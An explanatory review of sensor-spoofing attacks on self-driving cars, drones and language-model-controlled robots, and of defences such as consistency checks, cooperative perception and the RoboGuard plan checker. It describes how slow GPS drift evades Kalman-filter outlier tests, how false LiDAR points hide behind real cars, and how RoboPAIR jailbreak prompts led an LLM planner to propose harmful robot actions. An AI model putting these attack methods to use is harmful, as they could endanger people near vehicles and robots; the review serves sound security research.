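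The ATLAS benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks includes one network that combines camera and LiDAR data, LoGoNet. LoGoNet reported ghosts in 11% to 37% of cases, compared with 10% to 32% for CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR. Zhang, Panse and colleagues also simulated removal attacks, which succeeded in 68% to 100% of cases against LoGoNet and 77% to 100% against CenterPoint. The camera seems to have added little protection. However, a removal counted as successful unless the network placed a box accurately around the hidden vehicle, and cameras measure distance poorly. LoGoNet may sometimes have detected something but put it in the wrong place.

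### Weighting readings by their uncertainty

Position is a number, so software can average the readings instead of choosing between them. The usual method gives each reading a weight of one divided by its variance, the average squared size of its error. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Sensor fusion can average readings using weights based on how accurate each sensor normally is. If the errors are random and independent, these weights give the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average. A spoofed reading breaks this assumption but still receives the sensor's normal weight.

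Suppose a car's typical sideways error is 0.8 metres for GPS and 0.1 metres for LiDAR map matching. GPS gets 1.5% of the weight, so a spoofed GPS position 2 metres to the side moves the estimate by 3 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the LiDAR's typical error might rise to 2 metres. GPS then gets 86% of the weight, and the same spoofed position moves the estimate by 1.7 metres.

Most self-driving software applies this weighting over time with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the last estimate and the measured motion, then corrects the prediction with each new reading z:

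new estimate = prediction + K · (z − prediction), with K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. The filter gives the reading more weight when the prediction is less certain.

A separate test protects the filter from wild readings. It rejects a reading if

(z − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841.

Random errors exceed this limit only 5% of the time. The test is called a chi-squared test, after the statistical distribution that gives the limit.

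### A jump and a drift

Suppose a car drives straight along its lane and receives one GPS reading a second. Let P be 0.36 m² and R be 0.64 m², so their sum is 1 m² and K is 0.36. The filter then rejects any reading more than 1.96 metres from its prediction. One attacker moves the GPS position 10 metres sideways at once, while another moves it sideways by 10 centimetres every second.

| Spoofed GPS reading | Distance from prediction | Test value | Filter's response | Error in the estimate |
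|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 10 m | 10 m | 100 | Rejects | None |
| Drift after 1 second | 0.10 m | 0.01 | Accepts | 0.04 m |
| Drift after 10 seconds | 0.27 m | 0.08 | Accepts | 0.8 m |
| Drift after 100 seconds | 0.28 m | 0.08 | Accepts | 9.8 m |

The drift passes the consistency check because each accepted false reading shifts the filter's next prediction in the same direction. The filter compares the next GPS reading with that shifted prediction, so the difference never exceeds 28 centimetres.

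Even the 10-metre jump may eventually succeed if GPS is the only source of position. While the filter rejects readings, its prediction becomes less certain, so the test allows a larger gap between the prediction and the reading. If P grows by 0.13 m² a second, the growth that accepted readings cancel in normal operation here, the filter would accept the jump after a little over three minutes.

A false satellite signal does not affect a position found by matching LiDAR to the map, so that position can expose the drift. The software should compare the GPS and LiDAR positions without first mixing GPS into the LiDAR one. If the LiDAR's typical error is 0.1 metres, the difference between the readings has a variance of 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65 m², and the same test raises an alarm when they differ by about 1.6 metres, after 16 seconds of drift. If the LiDAR's typical error is 2 metres, the alarm comes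 after 43 seconds, when GPS is already 4.3 metres off.

### When GPS takes over the estimate

In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues tested whether GPS spoofing could exploit periods when the other sensors are uncertain. They targeted the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GPS, LiDAR map matching and motion sensors in a Kalman filter. Baidu had measured the software's normal error at about 5 centimetres.

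The researchers first searched for the most damaging series of false GPS positions in each ten-second stretch of data. They limited the search to offsets of up to 10 metres, because the filter treated larger ones as outliers. In simulated data without sensor noise, the best attack moved the position estimate by less than 8 centimetres. The LiDAR supplied five positions for every one from GPS and quickly corrected the error.

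The filter was less secure on data recorded during a real drive. In 76% of the stretches, even the best attack could not produce the 0.9-metre error needed to take a car off a local road. But in 14%, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The estimate had moved so far that the filter rejected the correct LiDAR positions as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It occurred mainly when both the filter's estimate and the LiDAR's position had large uncertainty.

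An attacker cannot see these numbers, but can watch how the car moves. The car steers towards the centre of its lane, so if its estimated position shifts right, the car moves left. In the proposed attack, a vehicle follows the target and applies a small, constant GPS error. If the target starts to leave its lane, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, so the attacker rapidly increases the error.

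With two minutes to attack, this method reached the distance needed to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recorded drives, and the distance needed to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Both stages were necessary for this success rate. On Apollo's own recording, the full method achieved the off-road goal in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the first stage alone and 10% for the second alone. Random false positions worked in less than 4% of attempts.

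The headline rates use the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying many combinations. When they chose settings in advance, using up to half a day of earlier attempts, the rates were about 84% and 81%. They also assumed the attacker could follow the car, control its GPS position and track its real position precisely. The Texas researchers who spoofed a drone and a yacht found such tracking difficult. The attack on Apollo altered recorded data, so no real car was driven off the road. For five of the six drives, however, the researchers had no LiDAR map and gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions, which made the attack harder.

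The study also tested two other Kalman filter designs, which were accurate only to within 1 to 2 metres. Random spoofing shifted the position estimate by at least the off-road distance in more than 95% of attempts against each design. Using several sensors therefore does not guarantee protection if the software combines their readings poorly.

### What attack studies leave out

Researchers have not tested most published attacks against sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 121 papers and counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested under sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan found the same imbalance in their review of 48 studies.

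Zhang and colleagues judge whether an attack could cause physical harm by drawing a graph of how its errors spread. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the software, or a physical result such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one error to cause the next. They also record in the nodes how precise the error is, how continuously the attacker can maintain it, and how far from the car it appears.

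Their LiDAR ghost example has two paths to hard braking. In the direct path, a spoofed LiDAR detection survives fusion and the planner brakes. This requires the LiDAR to dominate the fusion and the ghost to appear close to the car, where it is hardest to create. The longer path uses the moving ghost described earlier, whose predicted course crosses the car's. This ghost doesn't have to be close, but the false detection must still survive fusion and continue over many scans.

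The graph makes it easy to see which step an experiment has skipped. Its values are labels such as low, medium and high, so it does not give the probability of a crash. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their differences. Fifteen researchers reviewed graphs of attacks they had studied or knew well, and on each measure of accuracy at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handled uncertainty.

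Attackers often struggle to spoof sensors precisely, partly because they rarely know which sensors and software a car uses. In one attack in the survey, false GPS data distorts how the software corrects LiDAR points for the car's own motion. To calculate the right distortion, the attacker needs the car's current LiDAR data, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

Objects also become harder to hide from a sensor as they get closer. Lasers and bright light can distort a camera's view of a distant object, but a nearby object fills more of the picture. Reflective objects have hidden obstacles from some LiDARs at 5 metres, but worked less well at shorter range.

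A brief false reading may have no effect because tracking software can ignore it. Test systems that leave out such software can make attacks look more effective than they are. For example, researchers have attacked a neural network that Apollo uses to predict motion, but Apollo uses it only when a vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo predicts motion mainly from the lanes. An attack on the network alone may therefore have no effect on an ordinary road.

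Fusion can also create new weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues delayed LiDAR data by one second before combining it with camera images in a network called BEVFusion. The network then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although neither sensor had recorded anything false. At 60 km/h, a car moves almost 17 metres in a second, so the delayed points no longer matched the image. The demonstration used a recorded scene, but earlier attacks on processing speed had caused even longer delays. An attacker could cause this kind of failure by slowing down one sensor's software, without choosing where an object appears.

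### False points in line with a real car

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, tested four fusion networks against ghost objects that an attacker placed in the LiDAR data without regard to the camera. The attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the networks. The fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

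The researchers then designed an attack that uses a real vehicle in the camera image. Because a camera does not measure distance, a box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. False LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum match the camera's view of the car. The attacker puts them in front of or behind the real car, and the camera's correct detection helps the false points pass as a vehicle.

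In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 points at random positions about 7 metres behind it made the fusion network Frustum-PointNet report the car at the false distance. The network allowed only one object in each frustum, so the false car replaced the real one.

The main experiment simulated more than 75 million attacks on the KITTI driving data, using up to 200 false points. Between 15 and 40 metres, the attacks could use nearly every vehicle to create a ghost in all seven detectors tested, four of which used fusion. They could also make about half of the vehicles at 35 metres disappear from every detector except EPNET. A vehicle counted as vulnerable if at least one of many combinations of distance and number of points worked, so these figures are not success rates for a single attempt. A real attacker would not know in advance which combination to use.

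The frustum attack needs less control than earlier ghost attacks, since random points worked about as well as the outline of a car. But the simulated points still formed a cluster typically only 10 centimetres deep, and timing randomisation could spread them over metres. In the physical test, the researchers kept the spoofer and the LiDAR, an old VLP-16, stationary and moved a cluster of points along the line to a real car.

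A sensor that measures distance independently should help, because the attack relies on the camera's inability to measure depth. Radar, for example, could show that the real car was still at 25 metres. The camera image also allows a check on width, since a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres would have to be 2.3 metres wide to look the same at 32 metres. This check becomes easier as the false distance increases.

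### An object hidden from both sensors

An attacker can also try to deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, changed the shape of ordinary objects so that neural networks would fail to detect them in both camera images and LiDAR data. They again targeted Apollo, along with a camera detector used in Autoware. Such an object undermines the same assumption that at least one sensor will lead to the right answer, although, like a sticker on a stop sign, it isn't sensor spoofing.

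The researchers started with a 3D model of a traffic cone, a bench or a ride-on toy car. They calculated how each small shape change would affect the image and the point cloud, then adjusted the surface by about 3 centimetres on average. The calculation required full knowledge of the neural networks. Random changes of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of cases.

In simulations with the object 7 metres ahead, the cone and bench went undetected in all 100 scenes, and the toy car in 91% to 97%, depending on the combination of networks. An attack counted as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR networks missed the object. Even the "any" rule would have failed in these cases, because neither network detected the object. Objects designed for one combination of networks also went undetected by the others about 75% of the time.

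The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers 3D-printed an altered 75-centimetre cube and drove a LiDAR-equipped car around it. The LiDAR network detected the cube in only one of 108 scans, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal box. After losing access to the car, they tested both sensors in the laboratory with a small printed cone and a phone camera. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the fusion system detected a normal cone at 19 of 20.

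In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The simulation shows how the software responds once the attack has hidden the cone, but nobody tested a full-size cone against both sensors on a moving car.

Two coordinated spoofing attacks could produce a similar result without a physical object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an infrared projection that makes a camera detect a false object, along with false LiDAR points at the same position. The simulated attack compromised early fusion because the camera and LiDAR data agreed. But Khan inserted the false object directly into the sensor data. On the road, an attacker would have to aim both signals at a moving car and keep the two false objects aligned, which is much harder than editing a recording.

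### Checks on shadows and laser physics

Software can also reject an object that is physically impossible. CARLO, the occlusion check described earlier, looks for laser pulses that seem to pass through an object. Shadow-Catcher examines the area behind an object to decide whether its shadow in the point cloud looks real. SVF, which is built into the detector, scores each point by how well it fits the scene as viewed from the sensor.

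With CARLO, ordinary ghost objects close to the car succeeded much less often, but Hallyburton and colleagues found that it barely affected their frustum attack. The table shows how many otherwise successful attacks still worked with each check in place.

| Check | Tested with | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Four fusion networks | 99.8–100% |
| SVF | PointPillars, LiDAR only | 90% |
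| Shadow-Catcher | Four fusion networks | 58–91% |

CARLO does not flag false points placed behind a real car, because the car already blocks the laser pulses that would otherwise pass through them. Shadow-Catcher stopped more attacks, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, which makes it unusable in this form. The researchers rebuilt all three checks because the original code was not available. They also say Shadow-Catcher's original tests gave it the true positions of objects, which a car on the road does not have.

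Even ordinary ghosts can get past CARLO if they are far enough away. CARLO made little difference at 30 metres, because fewer laser pulses pass near a ghost at that distance and the evidence against it is weaker. An attacker who knows about the check can also make it reject real vehicles. Hallyburton and colleagues placed up to 200 random points behind a real car, which made the laser appear to pass through the car. At 50 metres, CARLO then rejected more than 40% of real cars.

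A 2021 system called LIFE checks for consistency between sensors by comparing camera and LiDAR data in several ways, so Khan, Islam and Hasan overstate the gap when they say the field lacks such defences. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, LIFE works well against ordinary ghost objects, but its developers reported that it cannot detect false points very near or behind real objects. The frustum attack places its false points in those positions.

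### Checks on motion over time

A false object that appears for only one scan is easy to reject. Tracking software predicts where each object should be in the next scan and ignores detections too far from the predicted position. This is the same kind of test that a Kalman filter applies to GPS readings, and attackers counter it the same way, by moving the false object gradually.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this with 65 false points behind a car 35 metres away at a junction. They moved the points closer in ten steps over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false detections and produced a track of an object that appeared likely to hit the victim in just over a second. In a second test, two cars were driving at the same speed on a motorway. Five false detections in one second made the car in front appear to pull away, which could lead the car behind to speed up and close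 the real gap. Both tests used a tracker the researchers had built. They also tested Apollo in a simulator, where a false object in front of a real car caused emergency braking.

Some detectors use earlier scans directly to detect objects. In the ATLAS tests, this helped against removal. PTT, which remembers 32 scans, missed the target in 50% to 99% of cases, compared with 77% to 100% for CenterPoint, which uses only the current scan. But all the detectors with memory relied mostly on the latest scan. In one setting, a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans missed the target in about 47% of cases when one scan was attacked and about 90% when all four were. The miss rate fell to about 15% as soon as one clean scan arrived, although the other three were still false.

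This makes recovery fast, but it can also make a detector lose a vehicle after one bad scan, even with several seconds of clean data. Tracking software can briefly fill the gap. A detector could give more weight to its memory when an object suddenly disappears, but it would then take longer to register that a real object had moved away.

### Checking a drone against its own motors

A drone's movement depends on its rotors, so the flight software can check whether its sensor readings are physically possible. If the rotors produce an upward thrust T, a drone of mass m should accelerate upwards at T/m − g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1.5 kg drone needs about 14.7 newtons to hover. If its accelerometer indicates an upward acceleration of 2 m/s², the rotors should be producing about 17.7 newtons. But if the motor speeds correspond to only 14.7 newtons, something is wrong with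 the readings, the motors or the model.

Wind, a changing load and worn propellers also cause differences, so the check needs a tolerance. Suppose it raises an alarm when the unexplained force reaches 5% of the drone's weight. An attacker who knows this can create a false acceleration of just under 0.5 m/s². If no other sensor corrects it, the position estimate will be off by about 25 metres after ten seconds. Adding up the unexplained force over time would reveal smaller false accelerations, but a steady wind could then set off the alarm. The detector for the spoofed yacht had the same problem with ocean currents.

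Zhang and colleagues conclude that checks in the control software work best against large or persistent errors and less well against subtle ones. The checks are better suited to the acoustic attacks on gyroscopes, which can make a drone appear to shake violently while its motors are running normally. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk also carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies for protection.

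### Comparing scans between vehicles

A laser aimed at one car does not normally affect the LiDAR on another. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) propose that nearby vehicles share their scans to expose false obstacles and recover hidden ones.

For each obstacle, the software marks the area on the ground that the obstacle covers or hides from the LiDAR. It then checks this area against a neighbouring car's scan. If the neighbour has a clear view and finds nothing there, the obstacle is probably fake. If the neighbour detects an obstacle where the first car reports open road, an attacker may have removed the obstacle from the first car's scan. The first car then updates the area it must avoid, and its controller keeps the car out of that area.

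The software also looks for points above the ground that do not belong to any detected object. This could help against the altered traffic cone, because the cone still reflects laser pulses even though the neural network fails to recognise it. A car that treated every unexplained group of points as an obstacle would be harder to fool this way, but it might also brake for spray or exhaust fumes.

In a driving simulator, the method correctly identified each type of attack, and the car reached its destination without hitting the obstacle. The simulation tested a few prepared situations and does not give a detection rate for ordinary traffic. The method assumes that at most one attack happens at a time, that a spoofer affects only one LiDAR, and that each vehicle knows its own position. GPS spoofing could break the last assumption and make two correct scans appear to disagree.

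An attacker who knows that a vehicle checks its scans against a neighbour's could use a second spoofer on the neighbour, although the two false objects would have to appear at the same place on the road. Sending a false scan over the radio link might be easier, since it would require no laser, and a digital signature would show only which vehicle sent the scan, not whether it was accurate. The check also requires another vehicle nearby, and there may be none on a quiet road at night.

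## Plan checkers for robots run by language models

A language model can plan for a robot by turning an instruction into a list of actions. These models make mistakes, and people can trick them into planning harmful actions, so researchers have built plan checkers that test the list against safety rules before the robot moves. A typical rule forbids the robot from entering a room with a person in it. To apply this rule, the checker has to use the robot's world model to find out where people are. A plan checker therefore depends on the robot's sensors, just as a braking rule does.

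### From an instruction to a list of actions

The planner receives the user's instruction, a list of functions the robot can carry out, and a text description of the surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) used a planner called SPINE, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. SPINE's description of the surroundings is a graph whose nodes are regions the robot can drive to and objects it has detected. The links show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object.

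The functions include goto(region) and inspect(object, question). If a user asks whether anything is near a computer, the planner might output goto(office_1) followed by inspect(desk_1, "What is on the desk?"). Other software then drives the robot.

SPINE refused almost all harmful requests that users stated plainly. But it produced a harmful plan in 92.3% of simulated trials when the prompts came from RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request until the model complies. Ravichandran and colleagues built their checker, RoboGuard, mainly to stop such attacks.

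### How RoboGuard checks a plan

The robot's designer gives RoboGuard a set of safety rules in plain English and the list of robot functions. While the robot works, RoboGuard also receives the current graph of regions and objects. A second language model applies each rule to the graph and writes constraints on what the robot may do. This model never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious prompt cannot influence it directly.

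The constraints use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, G(!goto(sidewalk_2)) means that at every step (G) the robot must not (!) go to sidewalk_2. Other constraints allow an action but limit what follows. G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))) means that a robot that goes to the doorway must eventually (F) do something else, so it does not block the exit.

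RoboGuard combines the constraints into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the planned actions in order and changes state after each one. The plan passes if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Otherwise, RoboGuard rejects the plan and outputs the safety constraints instead.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover the first stage, where the language model might write the wrong constraints.

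### How well it stops malicious prompts

The simulated tests used 70 harmful requests, such as hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit or finding a weapon. The researchers tried each request in three kinds of randomised environment, which gave 210 trials per attack method. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the RoboPAIR prompts from 92.3% to 2.3% and let through all the harmless tasks. An attacker who could read the graph and RoboGuard's constraints, and adapt the prompts to them, succeeded in 5.2% of trials.

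On a real wheeled robot, the researchers tried 35 harmful requests. The RoboPAIR prompts always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it.

The failures in simulation came from missing or unsuitable constraints. In some trials, for instance, RoboGuard had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In one set of environments, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the second model had to write its constraints without first reasoning step by step.

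Plan checkers can also miss a hazard in a long instruction. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which RoboGuard accepts a plan that leaves an oven on with its door open. The paper's own checker, RuleGraph, splits the instruction into parts and plans only the harmless ones. It blocked every attack in RoboGuard's benchmark and in a set of 97 longer instructions, and it completed the harmless part in 98.6% of cases on the benchmark and 83.5% on the longer instructions. RuleGraph also takes the description of the surroundings as given. For example, it rejects a plan to grab an object that is not at the robot's location, but it gets both locations from that description.

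### One rule with true and false object lists

In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, the graph places a person on sidewalk_2. A malicious prompt leads the planner to propose going there to find out whether a road sign, lamp post or bench could fall on the person. RoboGuard derives the constraint G(!goto(sidewalk_2)) from the rule "do not harm anyone" and rejects the plan.

Suppose a user instead makes a harmless request to check whether the pavements are clear, and the plan again includes going to sidewalk_2. The table shows how the same rule would work with a true object list and three false ones.

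| Object list given to the checker | Where the person really is | Constraint | Verdict on going to sidewalk_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | sidewalk_2 | Never go to sidewalk_2 | Reject |
| Person missing | sidewalk_2 | None | Accept |
| Person listed on sidewalk_1 | sidewalk_2 | Never go to sidewalk_1 | Accept |
| Ghost person added on sidewalk_2 | No one nearby | Never go to sidewalk_2 | Reject |

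The three false lists are hypothetical. In each row, the language model applies the rule sensibly, the automaton checks the plan correctly, and the proof about the second stage remains valid.

The robot in the real tests detected objects in camera images and estimated its own position mainly with LiDAR. In principle, blinding or blurring the camera could leave a person off the robot's list of detected objects, and projecting a figure could add a person who isn't there. False LiDAR points could shift the robot's estimated position and cause its software to link a person to the wrong region.

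The robot would not necessarily hit a person who is missing from the graph. Its navigation software normally uses range data to steer around obstacles, so it might still stop for someone the camera missed. But avoiding obstacles would not enforce RoboGuard's other rules, such as respecting privacy or staying out of hazardous areas. For example, a construction site missing from the graph may look like open ground to a LiDAR.

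Hiding a person can also make a deliberate attack harder, because the planner and the checker use the same graph. In one test on the real robot, the researchers prompted the planner to find a person and drive into them. The graph contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. If an attacker had hidden the person from the camera, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint, but the planner would have had no target either. Hiding a person is therefore more dangerous during a harmless task, when the robot may enter an occupied area by accident.

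### The assumption of a correct world model

Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard "requires an accurate world model" and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures. They leave this problem to separate safeguards for perception.

The researchers did not test sensor spoofing. In simulation, they supplied the graph themselves, so it was correct by definition, and even the strongest simulated attacker could read it but not change it. On the real robot, the graph came from working sensors and may have contained ordinary errors, but no one interfered with the sensors.

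The 2.3% figure therefore measures protection against malicious prompts. Models stronger than GPT-4o would probably write better constraints and might notice a graph that contradicts itself, but they could not detect a false graph that is consistent without other information to check it against.

### Robots that have no written plan

Some newer robots work without a written plan. They use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts: a visual encoder that converts each image into numbers, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces commands for the robot. Many VLA models output a short series of movements from a single observation, so one false image can affect several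 movements.

RoboGuard cannot check such a model directly, because there is no list of actions to read and often no list of objects. A checker can examine the movements instead. Taheri and colleagues describe one called VLSA, which represents obstacles and the robot's hand as ellipsoids and corrects a movement when a collision is imminent. VLSA still needs the obstacles' positions as input.

### Eight sensor attacks on four models

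The only systematic test of physical sensor attacks on VLA models comes from Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*. They tested four models: OpenVLA, its improved version OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast. Six of the eight attacks targeted cameras:

- a laser that blinds the camera
- a projected image
- coloured stripes from a flickering laser
- coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference
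- electromagnetic interference that joins parts of different frames
- ultrasound that blurs the image through the camera's stabiliser

The other two targeted the microphone that receives the user's instructions. One drowned out the instruction with noise that people cannot hear, and the other added a false command.

The researchers recorded how some attacks affected real sensors and took the effects of others from earlier papers. They then reproduced these effects in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms. LIBERO's four sets of tasks vary the positions of objects, the objects themselves, the goals and the length of the task. The researchers tested each camera attack at three strengths and measured how often the robot completed its task.

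OpenVLA was the most fragile model. Strong laser blinding and strong ultrasound blur each reduced its success rate to zero in all four sets. The other models did better, partly because they used more than one camera, but strong laser blinding still cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.4% to 5.6% in the set with varying objects.

For the physical tests, the researchers used a Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone. They trained the models further on an hour of human-controlled movements, then had the arm attempt to pick up and place blocks ten times for each combination of model and attack. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, OpenVLA-OFT in 8, and pi0 and pi0-fast in all 10. No model succeeded under laser blinding. Across all six camera attacks, the four models succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts, 11 of them with pi0.

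The microphone attacks had more varied effects. When noise drowned out the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, pi0-fast in 3 and the other two in none. The false command stopped OpenVLA-OFT every time, but pi0 and pi0-fast each succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts.

### Where the simulation and the real arm disagree

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the simulation and the physical tests, but the results for pi0 only partly support this. The table shows pi0's range of success rates across the four simulated task sets, with the camera attacks at full strength.

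| Attack on pi0 | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Joined frames | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 5–28% | 0 of 10 |
| False command added | 57–92% | 9 of 10 |

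The microphone results in simulation and on the real arm agree fairly well, but the camera attacks lowered success rates much more on the real arm. The gap is largest for the projected image, and bad luck is unlikely to explain it. If pi0's true success rate had been 77%, it would succeed at most once in ten attempts in only about one of 70,000 such tests. Other models had similar gaps. Under strong electromagnetic stripes, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 90% to 99% of simulated attempts but in none on the arm.

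Attacks that defeated a model in simulation generally worked on the real arm too, so the simulator is useful for finding weaknesses. But a model's high success under attack in simulation was poor evidence that it would withstand the same attack in reality.

Memorisation may explain part of the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have learned which actions belong to each simulated scene, so they could finish a task even with poor images. The microphone results support the idea that a familiar scene can make up for missing information. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 97.6% of tasks in the set with varying objects, where each scene has its own task, but only 10.2% in the set where the same scene can have different goals. The gap may also exist partly because the physical attacks were more disruptive than their simulated versions.

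### Training on attacked images

As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera attacks. This adversarial training helped OpenVLA most. Under medium ultrasound blur, its success rate in the set with varying objects rose from zero to 66.6%. The training helped little against joined frames, where the success rate in the same set rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%.

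The reported average loss of performance on clean images is about 3%. That matches the results for OpenVLA, but the average loss across all four models and task sets is only 1.4 percentage points. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for pi0 on long tasks.

Lu and colleagues report results for this defence only in simulation, against the same six kinds of attack that the models were trained on. The defence may work less well on a real robot, given the gap between the simulator and the arm.

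### A failed task is not a chosen false belief

These tests show that false sensor data can change a VLA model's movements. None of the robots had a rule checker, so the tests don't show whether one would have caught the dangerous movements.

The attacker also aimed only to make the task fail, which can happen without endangering anyone, as when the arm stops moving. Lu and colleagues did observe dangerous results. The gripper opened and dropped objects, and the arm hit its surroundings and sometimes picked up the wrong object or moved erratically. They do not report how often each occurred.

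To get a forbidden plan past RoboGuard, an attacker would usually have to give the robot specific false information, such as that an occupied room is empty. Most of the camera attacks damaged the image but didn't let the attacker choose the false information. The attacker did choose the content of the false voice command, which in simulation was an order not to move, but the command changed the robot's instructions, not its information about the room.

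### No published test of a spoofed plan checker

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 attacks and 61 defences published up to 15 August 2026. Half the attacks involve perception, but most of these use altered images or objects. *Phantom Menace* is the only one the survey classifies as physical sensor-signal injection. About a third of the defences protect the planning stage.

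None of the listed attacks spoofs a sensor to get a plan past a checker. Only four affect the robot's description of its surroundings or its own state. Two of them plant hidden triggers during training, and a third targets a model that predicts how a scene will change. The fourth, from *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), comes closest. It used software to insert false range readings, which changed a language model's decision in all 90 simulated runs, but the paper's message filter did not inspect sensor data.

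As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a plan checker under sensor spoofing. The list from Liu, Guo and colleagues doesn't prove this, because they describe each paper only briefly and say they may have missed some in a fast-moving field. But Taheri and colleagues' October 2026 paper also tests its checkers with malicious instructions and an assumed description of the surroundings.

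The surveys treat RoboGuard's dependence on sensors inconsistently. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that even a perfectly implemented plan checker can approve an unsafe plan if its information is forged. But they count RoboGuard among eight defences that cover the world state, though it uses that state without verifying it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists prompts and constraints as the ways to subvert RoboGuard and omits its graph of objects.

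Liu, Chen and colleagues describe how a related kind of checker could fail. In their hypothetical example, a robot's checker predicts the next three seconds before approving each movement. A sticker near a glass door corrupts the robot's visual information, so the checker predicts a clear path and approves a movement into the door. They propose measuring how often a checker predicts that an unsafe action is safe. This requires a record of the prediction, the checker's decision and what the robot then did, which they say no public benchmark provides.

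## What a rule checker can guarantee when some sensors lie

The last premise of the argument about rule checkers is that the checker has no independent way to find out what is true. RoboGuard had none, because it got its whole description of the surroundings from one graph. A machine with several sensors may have one. Control theorists have worked out how many sensors a machine needs for its software to recover the true state when some readings are false, and what the machine can safely do with fewer.

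### What a proof of safety covers

A proof that a checker keeps a machine safe normally applies to the state estimate, and it covers the real machine only while the estimate's error stays within an assumed limit. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to brake, and its distance readings are never off by more than 2 metres. If the car brakes as soon as a reading falls to 22 metres, the obstacle is at least 20 metres away. But if a spoofer changes a reading from 15 metres to 80, the error is 65 metres and the proof no longer covers the real car.

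*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this idea to machines with more complicated motion. The controller subtracts an allowance for estimation error from its safety margin, and the paper proves that the real machine then stays safe.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) notes that most work on safety filters assumes perfect information about the state. It presents a filter for machines that use a neural network to estimate their position from camera images. The filter assumes that an attacker changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount, calculates the range of states that the original image could have shown, and chooses a command based on the worst of them. In a simulation, small pixel changes steered a taxiing aircraft off a 20-metre-wide runway, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when the filter was used.

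This guarantee holds only if pixel changes stay within a set limit, and a projected pedestrian or a laser pointed at the lens can far exceed it. For spoofing, a better assumption is that the attacker can reach only some of the sensors but can change their readings by any amount.

### Why it takes three sensors to correct one

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the same obstacle, and at most one gives a false reading. If they read 15, 15 and 80 metres, the obstacle is at 15 metres, because a distance of 80 metres would mean that two readings were false. With only two sensors, reading 15 and 80 metres, a rule checker cannot determine the distance, because either reading could be the false one.

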